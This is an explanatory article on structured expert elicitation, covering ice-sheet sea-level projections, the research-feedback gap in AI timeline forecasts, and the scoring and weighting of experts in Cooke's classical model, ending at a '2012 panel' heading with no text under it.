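# Structured expert elicitation where models lack a process: ice sheets and AI timelines

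## What expert elicitation is and when a model needs it

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their uncertainty about a quantity as probabilities. Analysts use it when they need a number that no measurement, theory or trusted model yet supplies. Risk analysts in the nuclear industry have long used it, and since the 1990s climate scientists have applied it to the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases and to the future of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. AI forecasters face a similar gap at the point where AI begins to do the research that improves AI, and they have mostly filled it with their own estimates.

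The gap is easy to overlook because models always produce some range. A team runs several models, or one model with many settings, and reports the spread of the results. That spread reflects only the processes inside the models, so if every model omits a process, the range can be too narrow to include the true value. Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* with a shaded band and a dashed line leaving it. The band represents differences between models and natural variability, which a probability distribution can express. The dashed line represents what they call deep uncertainty, where experts disagree about how to describe a process at all.

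The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes a rough allowance for this. *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, by Lam and Majszak, explains that for global temperature, the IPCC takes the range that holds 90% of model results and calls it only "likely", its term for a chance of at least 66%. This lowers confidence in the range but doesn't identify the missing process or the direction in which it would change the result.

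### How an ice sheet loses mass

An ice sheet gains mass from snowfall. It loses mass when meltwater runs off its surface and when glaciers carry ice to the sea, where it melts or breaks away as icebergs. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections of Future Sea Level*, call these processes accumulation, runoff and discharge. Snowfall and melt depend mainly on the air above the ice, while discharge depends mainly on the ocean. At the coast, a glacier lifts off its bed at the grounding line and continues as a floating ice shelf. The shelf presses against the sides of its bay and holds back the ice behind it. When warm water thins the shelf from below, the shelf holds the ice back less and the glacier speeds up.

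The brake matters most in West Antarctica, where most of the ice rests on ground that is below sea level and slopes down inland. Vaughan's *West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* describes the process glaciologists fear there, known as marine ice sheet instability. The ice stays on its bed only because it is too thick to float. If the margin thins enough to lift off, less of the bed resists the flow. The ice speeds up, snowfall can no longer replace what is lost, and the thinning spreads inland, so the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, retreats again. Because the bed slopes down inland, each retreat leaves thicker ice at the grounding line, and thicker ice flows out faster. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, a research programme on the region's glaciers, estimates that a complete collapse would raise sea level by more than 3 metres, while Vaughan estimates about 5.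 It is less certain that the retreat would keep sustaining itself, since several theoretical studies in the 1990s suggested that fast-flowing streams within the ice could hold the grounding line steady.

A newer hypothesis, marine ice cliff instability (MICI), begins with the loss of an ice shelf, which leaves the grounded ice ending in a cliff. If the cliff is too tall to support its own weight, its face collapses and exposes another tall cliff behind it, so the retreat sustains itself. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the 2016 *Nature* study that brought the idea to wide attention as a bombshell, because glaciologists had expected the vulnerable glaciers to take centuries to collapse.

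Figures collected by Bamber and colleagues show how much one process can change a projection. A 2008 study put the largest physically plausible Antarctic contribution to sea level by 2100 at 62 centimetres. The first simulation to include cliff collapse, in 2016, gave 105 centimetres. Revised simulations in 2021 brought the 95th percentile down to 60 centimetres. Glaciologists still dispute how far cliff collapse applies to Antarctica today, so modellers are making a judgement whether they include it or leave it out.

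### Why the ice models were immature

Glaciologists had little to test their models against. Before 1991, satellites gave them only patchy views of the Amundsen Sea coast, in summer and under clear skies, and field parties hardly ever went there. That coast is now the part of West Antarctica that worries them most. The ERS-1 satellite, launched in 1991, carried radar that worked through cloud and polar night. Vaughan recounts that its first five years of height measurements showed no coherent change over most of the area it covered, but that the surface around Pine Island and Thwaites glaciers was sinking by more than 10 centimetres a year. A second analysis found that part of Pine Island's grounding line had retreated by almost a kilometre a year between 1992 and 1998.

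The models of the time did not reproduce these changes. Work on the IPCC's 2001 assessment began before most of the satellite results came in, and the assessment concluded that Antarctica would add little to sea level over the next hundred years. Its range was too low because the models lacked the relevant process, and more runs would not have helped.

More data have only partly solved this problem. Satellite records cover a few decades, while an ice sheet's response can take thousands of years. How easily the ice slides depends partly on conditions at its base, which lie under kilometres of ice and will probably never be fully observable. Bamber and colleagues cite a comparison published in 2021 in which few models could reproduce recent observations, and estimates for Antarctica differed even on whether the ice sheet was adding to sea level or reducing it. Even for surface melt in Greenland,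 which is supposed to be the well-understood part, the computed runoff varied by a factor of three when modellers fed identical climate data for 1980–2012 into different models.

Lam and Majszak add reasons that apply to any climate tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small push produces a large change. Modellers tune their models to observations from a period that may contain no tipping. Studying rare events requires many long simulations, which take a lot of computing time. Modellers also tend to discard runs that show abrupt changes because they suspect an error in the code or settings. This is worrying because it removes abrupt changes from the published spread of results.

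### The process missing from AI forecasts

An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a good software engineer. A takeoff model starts roughly where the timeline ends and estimates how fast AI advances once it does much of the research that improves it. A forecaster can begin a timeline by extending a measured trend, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems complete. But most of the data behind any such trend comes from years when people did nearly all the research. When AI takes over a large share of that work, better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI, and the old trend may no longer hold.

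A simple calculation shows why the result is hard to predict. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, and that each further doubling of ability takes *r* times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of *r*/2 at each step. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 3, each takes one and a half times as long, so progress slows down. Real research also needs computing power for experiments, so doubling AI's ability may not double the speed of research. Nobody has a long record of AI-run research from which to measure these quantities, so they enter the models as judgmental parameters, which are inputs that someone has set by considered estimate.

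The parallel with ice sheets is close but not exact, because glaciologists have geological evidence of past collapses. About 14,500 years ago, sea level rose by 2 to 4 centimetres a year for several centuries. Bamber and colleagues point out that experts can weigh this evidence even though modellers find it hard to build into a simulation. AI forecasters have no comparable precedent, so they must argue from other technologies and from the first signs in AI itself.

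### Quantiles and calibration

Expert elicitation means seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. This definition comes from *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk by Morgan, an engineer who helped bring the method into climate research. Organisers usually ask for only a few points on a distribution, called quantiles or percentiles, rather than the whole distribution.

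Suppose an organiser asks a glaciologist how many centimetres West Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100, and she answers 1, 8 and 40 for her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 1, a 50% chance that it is below 8, and a 5% chance that it is above 40. Her three numbers divide the possible values into four bands, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

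This is a target question, because nobody can check the answer before 2100. The organiser can also ask her twenty seed questions in the same form, drawn from her field, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. If she judges her uncertainty well, about one true value should fall in her lowest band, nine in each of the middle bands and one in the highest. If six of the twenty fall outside her 5–95% ranges, where she should expect two, she is probably overconfident. Calibration, or statistical accuracy, is the match between an expert's stated probabilities and the share of true values in each band. Calibration is not enough by itself, because an expert who always gives enormous ranges will catch nearly every true value but be of little use to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall. Organisers therefore also measure informativeness, which is how concentrated an expert's distributions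 are compared with a flat background distribution.

### Surveys, Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and structured expert judgement

Organisers can choose from several established protocols, which differ in how much the experts talk to each other, whether they are tested, and how their answers are combined into one. The comparison below largely follows Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the options for a project on measuring what AI can do, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

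| Protocol | Contact between experts | What organisers score | Rule for combining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | None; each expert fills in a questionnaire once | Nothing | Usually an average with equal weights |
| Delphi | Indirect; experts answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and may revise, over two or more rounds | Nothing | Equal weights, after the feedback has had its effect |
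| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Experts answer alone, discuss with a facilitator, then answer alone again | Seed questions | Average of the second answers, weighted by seed scores |
| Consensus methods such as SHELF, the Sheffield method | Extensive, usually face to face, under a facilitator | Nothing | The group works towards one agreed answer |
| Structured expert judgement (SEJ), in its classical form | Little or none while answering | Seed questions | Average weighted by seed scores |

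Some authors use "structured expert judgement" for all of these methods. Bamber and colleagues use it only for the method in the last row, which tests and weights the experts.

Discussion can bring out a result that only one expert knows about, and it can show people from different disciplines that they are reading the same question differently. Baret and colleagues therefore recommend interactive methods for small, mixed groups and complex questions, and mathematical averaging for large groups or long lists of questions. However, a confident speaker may sway the group, or members may talk each other into a narrower or more extreme view than the evidence supports. A good facilitator reduces this risk, but an outsider cannot tell by how much from the final consensus.

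With equal weights, an expert who judges uncertainty badly counts as much as one who judges it well. Performance weights, which are based on experts' scores on a test, correct for this. But Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the test may alienate the experts who take it.

Experts also don't always follow a protocol as designed. The OECD project chose a modified Delphi in which computer scientists rated AI's ability to answer questions from human tests, met online for three hours, and could then revise their ratings. During the meetings they often explained how they would change an answer, but nobody went back to the survey afterwards to change it, so the organisers had to supplement the averages with their own account of the discussion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose IDEA for a related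 problem, the harm that criminals could do with AI-assisted cyberattacks, because historical data are scarce. They ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each step of an attack, then combine the steps by random sampling.

### Climate elicitations before 2012

Granger Morgan and David Keith published one of the earliest climate elicitations in 1995. They asked climate scientists for their subjective judgements and, according to Lam and Majszak, used the answers to identify how much different factors contributed to uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a given increase in carbon dioxide. CCSP (2008), a draft report of the US Climate Change Science Program, cites their study among the elicitations that can bring out the full range of expert views, because there is no group discussion to discourage extreme ones. At least five more climate elicitations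 had followed by 2010. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* gives the main argument for such elicitations, which is that experts can allow for known flaws in climate models.

West Antarctica was an obvious candidate for expert elicitation. In the mid-1990s the IPCC had declined to estimate how likely the ice sheet was to collapse. In *Risk estimation of collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet*, Vaughan and Spouge (2002) objected that such a refusal leaves policymakers with no scientific basis for a response. They used a Delphi process to put the question to an interdisciplinary panel. The panel thought the ice sheet would most likely not collapse in the next few centuries, but gave a 5% probability that West Antarctica would be raising sea level by at least 10 millimetres a year within 200 years.

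At 10 millimetres a year, a rise of 5 metres takes five centuries. A press account carried by SpaceNews reported a 5% chance that collapse would occur within 200 years, which is a much stronger claim than the wording of that target question supports.

Kasperson, Bohn and Goble, in *Assessing the Risks of a Future Rapid Large Sea Level Rise*, examined the reasoning behind the panel's 5% estimate. The experts agreed on little about which mechanisms mattered or which route to collapse was most likely, and they thought their own diagram of causes probably understated the complexity. They found it somewhat easier to estimate the time until a collapse than its probability. None called a collapse impossible. The 5% is a fair summary of a divided panel, but because nobody had scored the panellists, it doesn't show whose estimates deserved belief.

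Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, surveyed 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006. Each expert completed an interactive computer questionnaire alone and could later revise their answers after seeing the compiled results. The main events were a shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the melting of Greenland's ice sheet, the disintegration of West Antarctica's, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift towards persistent El Niño conditions. For each event, experts could give a lower and an upper probability that warming up to 2200 would trigger it, meaning start it or make it inevitable. Nine experts declined to give any probabilities.

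These intervals let an expert with no idea answer 0 to 1, and about a third of all the intervals covered at least half of that scale. According to Lam and Majszak, the questionnaire also had experts imagine a colleague twenty years in the future judging their work, so that they would avoid ranges that were too narrow.

Combining the answers was harder because Kriegler and colleagues could not score the experts' past performance. They used the experts' ratings of their own expertise to pick a core group for each event. They then let each expert's weight vary between zero and twice an equal share, and kept the most cautious result. The probability of triggering at least one of the five events was at least 0.16 for warming of 2–4 °C above the 2000 level, and at least 0.56 for warming above 4 °C. With equal weights, these lower bounds were 0.36 and 0.69. The upper bounds were close to 1, so they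 were of almost no use to planners.

The lower bounds were still useful because they contradicted the common assumption that such events were remote. Volunteers may have been more worried than their colleagues, as Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge, but many were willing to give zero as their lower probability. They did so in 71% of answers for low warming and 10% for high warming. A smaller 2007 study, based on detailed interviews with 12 scientists, had found similar disagreement about the Atlantic circulation. Among those who thought a shutdown possible, the probabilities for 2100 under high warming ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. With a spread that wide, the combined answer depends largely on how the experts are weighted. None of these pre-2012 panels had tested weights, but the ice-sheet panels of 2012 and 2018 did.

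### When elicitation is worth its cost

A formal elicitation takes months of preparation and much of the experts' time. For its first attempt, the OECD project brought its experts together for two days to work through 113 test questions, with travel and hotels to pay for. The European Food Safety Authority describes less demanding alternatives in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, from a streamlined "semi-formal" elicitation down to the judgement of a single expert. For a parameter that has little effect on a model's output, one careful person's estimate is probably enough.

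The full procedure makes most sense when people must make a decision before research can answer the question. Morgan insists that elicitation is not a low-cost alternative to research. If a few years of measurement would settle a question and nothing important depends on the answer before then, the money should go to measurement. But somebody will choose the height of sea walls and the strictness of safety rules now, with or without a stated probability.

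The experts also need to know something the model leaves out. Glaciologists had the geological record, satellite data and long experience of where their simulations went wrong. If the panel knows only the model's output, its answers will reproduce the model's spread with personal noise added. Lam and Majszak discuss a milder version of this worry, in which experts learn from models built by other experts and both end up too confident.

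The precision required must also be realistic. Kasperson and colleagues argued that a panel that struggles to agree on a probability of a few per cent cannot credibly estimate one of 0.1%. Elicitation may therefore establish that the risk of a catastrophe is not negligible, yet be unable to show that it is acceptably small.

Structured expert judgement also needs good seed questions. These must come from the experts' own field, have answers that are known or due soon, and resemble the target question closely enough that skill on one carries over to the other. Without such questions, the organisers can still publish the range of opinion, but they will have no evidence about which experts judge their own uncertainty well.

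## How to test experts and combine their answers

The best-known way to score experts on seed questions is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft in the late 1980s. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because the organisers treat each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and measure how well the seed answers support it.

The organisers write seed questions and target questions in the same form, and every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. The organisers then score the answers to the seed questions and give no weight to experts who score below a set cutoff. They average the remaining experts' distributions into a single distribution, weighting each expert by score.

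Credentials are a poor substitute for this test. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that experts' ratings of one another are related to experience and publication records but not to performance on questions with known answers. Poor performance is also common. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected data from 49 panels run since 2006, in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. For about three quarters of the experts, a statistician would reject the hypothesis that their stated probabilities were accurate at the usual 5% level.

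### How the scores work

Suppose there are *N* seeds. The organisers count how many true values fell in each of an expert's four bands, from lowest to highest, and divide the counts by *N* to get the observed shares, *s*₁ to *s*₄. The expected shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄, are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The gap between the two sets is

*T* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

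where an empty band adds nothing. *T* is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and there are many seeds, *T* follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three, because any three shares fix the fourth). The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable is at least as large as *T*. A score near 1 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would usually show a worse match through bad luck alone. A score near 0 means that bad luck is a very unlikely excuse.

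To measure informativeness, the organisers turn the three percentiles into a full distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each band. The outer bands need end points, so the organisers take the smallest range that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, and extend it by 10% on each side. For percentages they can simply use 0 to 100. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of this range that the four bands take up, the informativeness of the answer is

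*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

and the expert's score is the average over the seeds. When answers span several orders of magnitude, the organisers do the same on a logarithmic scale.

On a scale of 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 gets an informativeness score of 0.55. With percentiles of 40, 50 and 60, the score is 1.15, so halving the range roughly doubles the score here. The score also depends on how the expert spreads probability within the range. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also give about 1.15, because the expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

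An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy times their informativeness, or zero if their accuracy is below the cutoff. Informativeness usually varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while accuracy varies by factors of thousands or more. The weight therefore depends mostly on accuracy, and an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

### A worked example

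Suppose three experts answer sixteen seed questions whose answers are percentages. Ana's 90% ranges are about 40 percentage points wide, Ben's about 20 and Carla's about 10, which gives them informativeness scores of about 0.55, 1.15 and 1.76.

| Expert | True values in each band | *T* | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Share of weight, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 7, 7, 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 93% |
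| Ben | 3, 5, 5, 3 | 8.57 | 0.036 | 1.15 | 0.041 | 7% |
| Carla | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 26.15 | 0.000009 | 1.76 | 0.000016 | 0.003% |

Ana's outer shares are each 1/16 (0.0625), and her inner shares are each 7/16 (0.4375). Each outer band adds 0.0625 × ln(1.25) = 0.0139, and each inner band adds 0.4375 × ln(0.972) = −0.0123. The four terms sum to 0.0032, and multiplying by 32 gives 0.10. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.10 about 99% of the time.

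Ten true values fell outside Carla's 90% ranges, when she should expect one or two. Under equal weighting, she would supply a third of the pooled distribution. Performance weighting gives her almost no weight, although her answers are the most informative. A cutoff of 0.05 would exclude Ben too, leaving only Ana's answers.

Small changes in the counts can change an expert's weight a great deal. If two of Ben's six misses had landed just inside his ranges, his counts would be 2, 6, 6 and 2, his accuracy would be 0.40, and his share of the weight would rise from 7% to 46%. Sixteen seeds are enough to show that Carla performs poorly, but too few to compare Ben with Ana with much confidence.

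The accuracy score also does little to expose ranges that are too wide. An expert whose ranges contain all 16 true values, with eight below her medians and eight above, still gets a respectable score of 0.34. Only her low informativeness reduces her weight.

Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between high scores, and give an example with ten seeds. Two experts have identical 5th and 95th percentiles, but one expert's median exactly equals the true value for four seeds. A value equal to the median counts as falling in the band below it, so this expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, the highest score possible with ten seeds. With so few seeds, the chi-square curve also only roughly approximates the true distribution of *T*. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. But the weighting formula uses the full difference, so an expert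 who scores 0.83 gets about twice the weight of an equally informative expert who scores 0.39.

A real panel shows the same spread as the invented one. In a 2012 study that Colson and Cooke describe, nine experts estimated the damage that species arriving by ship had done to the US Great Lakes. The thirteen seed questions covered topics such as commercial fish catches and spending on angling in 2006, and US agencies published the answers after the interviews. Accuracy scores ranged from about 0.000000002 to 0.45. Two experts cleared the cutoff and split the weight roughly 65 to 35. Their pooled distribution scored 0.93 for accuracy, against 0.044 for the equally weighted one. Both methods gave similar median estimates of damage, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

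### Why there is a cutoff

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, requires experts to be weighted using a strictly proper scoring rule, under which they can expect their highest score only by reporting what they believe. He rejects skipping the individual scores and having a computer search for the weights that make the pooled expert perform best, because those weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did. An expert's influence would look haphazard, and experts might tilt their answers towards the result they wanted.

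If an expert reports her true percentiles, she should expect the observed shares to approach 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 as the number of seeds grows. *T* then keeps its chi-square distribution however many seeds there are, so her chance of clearing the cutoff stays steady and her expected weight stays above zero.

Suppose she narrows her ranges to look more informative, although she believes that 20% of the true values will fall outside them. As *N* grows, the observed shares should settle at values that differ from the expected ones. The bracket in the formula then approaches a fixed positive number, and *T*, which is 2*N* times the bracket, grows without limit. Eventually she falls below any cutoff and gets zero weight, however informative her answers are. Without a cutoff, she would always keep a little weight, which she could increase by narrowing her ranges.

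Cooke's proof applies to a fixed cutoff and a very long list of seeds. Panels usually have ten or twenty seeds, and the organisers choose the cutoff after the scoring. They try each expert's accuracy as the cutoff, score the resulting pooled answers on the seeds as they would a panel member's, and keep the version with the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. The guarantee of honesty therefore doesn't strictly hold for any actual panel.

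Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, also asked whether the weights reward honesty on each separate question. Strictly, they don't, because the accuracy score depends only on how many true values fall in each band. With twenty seeds, an expert could give one absurdly high range, one absurdly low range, and eighteen answers with absurd medians, and still get perfect counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1.

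The alternative of scoring each question separately and adding up the results also has a flaw, which Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. An expert who gives heads a probability of one half gets the same score on every toss, whichever side comes up. Her total is therefore the same after 50 heads in 100 tosses as after 100 heads, although 100 heads would show that she was badly wrong about the coin. A score must cover the whole set of answers to reveal this error.

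The cutoff often removes most of the panel. In 15 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, one expert received all the weight. Cooke argues that the experts with no weight would add little to what the others supply, and that their answers still help to set the background range. Still, someone reading about "a panel of twelve experts" should check how many of them received any weight.

### Errors must be independent

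The chi-square calculation is valid only if each true value falls into its band independently of the others. If all sixteen seeds concern the same glacier and an expert slightly underestimates how warm the water beneath it is, most of her answers will be too low. The formula then counts this single mistake as many separate ones.

If Carla's sixteen seeds carried only as much evidence as four independent ones, the correct calculation would use her observed shares with *N* = 4, giving an accuracy of 0.09 instead of 0.000009. Related seeds can also make an expert look more accurate than they are, because one lucky assumption may produce several good answers.

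Cooke describes independent errors as something the person commissioning the study wants, and he doesn't claim that experts' errors are independent. An expert who saw her first few answers miss might widen her later ranges, but the exercise is meant to find experts whose ranges are already well calibrated. This justifies the standard that experts have to meet, but it doesn't make overlapping seed questions any more informative, so organisers still have to spread their seed questions across different causes of error.

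### Averaging densities and averaging quantiles

Once the organisers have weighted the experts, they can average the answers in two ways that sound alike but give very different results. The classical model averages densities, so the pooled probability of any outcome is the weighted average of the probabilities the experts gave it. Many analysts instead average quantiles, taking the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, of their medians and of their 95th percentiles.

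Cooke and colleagues illustrate the difference with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the true value. Averaging densities leaves half the probability near each expert's answer, so the pooled range runs from about 0 to 11. Quantile averaging always gives a range as wide as the average of the individual ranges, so the stated uncertainty doesn't reflect how far apart the experts' answers are.

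Let *F*⁻¹(*q*) and *G*⁻¹(*q*) be the two experts' values at quantile *q*. Averaging them gives *H*⁻¹(*q*) = ½[*F*⁻¹(*q*) + *G*⁻¹(*q*)]. The slope of a quantile curve is one divided by the density at that point, so differentiating both sides gives 1/*h* = ½(1/*f* + 1/*g*). The combined density *h* is therefore the harmonic mean of the experts' densities *f* and *g*, each evaluated at that expert's value for quantile *q*.

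Averaging experts' quantiles has often scored poorly for statistical accuracy in real panels. Colson and Cooke report that, with equal weights, averaged quantiles scored below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels and below 0.001 in nine. The lowest score for equally weighted densities was 0.04. Some statisticians, including Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler in 2013, still recommend averaging quantiles because averaging densities can produce very wide distributions.

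How the answers are combined matters even to someone who wants only a best guess. For one seed question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of their pooled distributions were close to the true value of 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the equally weighted pooled median, and 1.65 times the error from the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement thus comes from pooling full distributions. Weighting the experts by performance reduces the typical error by only about another 12%.

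### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Performance weights should do well on the seed questions used to set them. On those questions, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke analysed, which ran between 2006 and March 2015. Its combined score, accuracy times informativeness, was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting.

A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights. The target questions would be ideal, but their answers are rarely known in time, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of a panel's seeds, scored both pooled experts on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. With ten seeds, there are 45 such splits.

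Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. The typical ratio fell to 1.44. The drop was large in the Great Lakes panel, where the performance-weighted expert had more than ten times the combined score of the equally weighted one on the panel's own seeds, but only a 2% advantage on held-out seeds. Equal weighting won in the other seven panels, including the 2012 ice-sheet panel, where the ratio was 0.88.

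The gain came entirely from informativeness. On held-out seeds, performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones but had only about three quarters of their statistical accuracy. Doubling informativeness roughly halves the width of a 90% range. This trade suits someone who needs a usable range and can tolerate a slightly higher chance that the true value falls outside it, but someone designing for the worst case may prefer the wider range.

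Larger data sets give similar results. Cooke and colleagues repeated the analysis with 49 panels, and performance weighting won in 42, with a typical ratio of 1.63. Average accuracy on held-out seeds was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. Both figures are acceptable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The 49 panels include most or all of the earlier 33, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result. Colson and Cooke added independent data from 40 older panels to their own 33 and, using a slightly different index, found that performance weighting won in 54 of the 73.

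These counts treat every panel as a separate trial, although some are closely related. Cooke's list of the 33 panels includes six on grants to enrol children in health insurance, and performance weighting won all six. If those six count as one panel, performance weighting won 21 of 28, which would still happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### The case for equal weights

Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights work on questions that weren't used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 panels he examined, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng applied the method to more panels and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 panels, but no significant difference when they extended the set to 40.

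Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. For example, suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. Both experts fit the record equally well, so they get equal weight, and the pooled probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads fits the remaining record four times as well as the other and gets four fifths of the weight. The pooled probability of tails falls to 0.32, and the analyst then scores the pool on the removed tail. Repeating this for each of ten tosses reduces the likelihood of the results to about a hundredth of what it would be with equal weights.

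The bias is real, and it also somewhat disadvantages performance weighting when analysts hold out 20% of the seed questions. But it arises because removing a single seed question changes the weights so much, which is a weakness of the weights themselves.

Cooke also found errors in the rival calculations. For six of Lin and Cheng's first 28 panels, he could not work out which study they had used. For a panel on movable water barriers, they gave performance weighting a combined score of 0.06, but the published figure was 0.54. Equal weighting scored 0.13, so the discrepancy put performance weighting behind equal weighting instead of ahead. This is a good reason to discount their results, but Cooke invented the classical model and is an author of the main studies in its favour. Critics such as Bolger and Rowe have argued that only controlled experiments can settle the dispute.

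Cooke and colleagues have since tried a test that avoids splitting the seeds. If experts differ only through luck or tiredness, shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel should leave the pattern of scores much the same. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. In 20 panels, the real average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. This shows that some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty, and that the difference lasts from one question to the next.

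Cooke and colleagues go too far in concluding that lasting differences between experts undermine equal weighting. Such differences are useful only if a dozen or so seeds can measure them, and their own example from the 2018 ice-sheet panel gives reason to doubt this. When the weights were calculated for each of the 560 ways to choose 13 of the panel's 16 seeds, eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate the weights of a particular panel.

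Economists who combine forecasts have also found for decades that a simple average is hard to beat, because weights estimated from a short record contain errors of their own. Hanea and Nane accept that equal weights often do well for central estimates, but favour performance weights for describing uncertainty. They advise against performance weights when every expert scores terribly, say below 0.0001, because the formula may then give all the weight to the least bad expert.

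The quality of the best expert seems to matter most. In Colson and Cooke's cross-validation, the typical ratio was 1.54 when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.05, and 1.14 when it was below. The number of experts and the number of seeds made no clear difference. A sensible organiser will therefore calculate both pooled distributions, check them on held-out seeds, and rely on performance weights only if at least one or two experts scored well.

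### Choosing seed questions

All of this depends on the seed questions. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better on them than other people, and that the results don't predict how well experts answer questions in their own field. Questions from their field don't work either if the experts can remember the answers or look them up.

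The best seed questions are about the near future of the experts' own subject. If the target is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, the organisers might ask in November about a figure that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Unpublished data and unusual breakdowns of existing data are the next best sources. Sometimes the organisers have to use questions from a neighbouring subject. One panel dealt with a parasite that had newly appeared in one species of oyster. The organisers had no data on that combination, so they asked about the same parasite in another species of oyster and a related parasite in the same species.

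Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, based on experience rather than controlled studies. The wording matters as much as the number. If experts normally think in terms of a ratio, a question about its inverse mostly tests their arithmetic. Questions about small counts are also a problem, because an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased can only give zero as her 5th percentile, and so cannot express her uncertainty properly. One or two specialists who will not be on the panel should try out the questions beforehand.

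Organisers can often spot bad seeds from the answers. If everyone gives a narrow range around the true value, they probably already knew it. If nearly everyone misses on the same side, the wording may be ambiguous, or the whole field may share a mistaken belief. The organisers need to find out which, because they should drop an ambiguous question but keep one that exposes a shared mistake. A seed may also be bad if removing it sharply changes the pooled distribution. Cooke (2008) describes removing seeds and experts one at a time as a routine check on every study.

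Even good seed questions measure only how well experts make the kind of judgement being tested. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts gave percentiles for single quantities and also judged how strongly pairs of quantities depend on each other. Experts who did better on one task tended to do worse on the other. A high score on percentiles is therefore no reason to trust an expert's view of whether two ice sheets would lose mass together.

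## How the ice-sheet elicitations were run and what they found

Researchers have used the classical model twice to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level, with one panel in 2012 and a larger one in 2018. They started because the IPCC's 2007 projection of an 18 to 59 centimetre rise by 2100 left out the part of the ice sheets' contribution that the models could not yet represent (Resources, *Quantifying Uncertainty on Thin Ice*).

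### The 2012 panel

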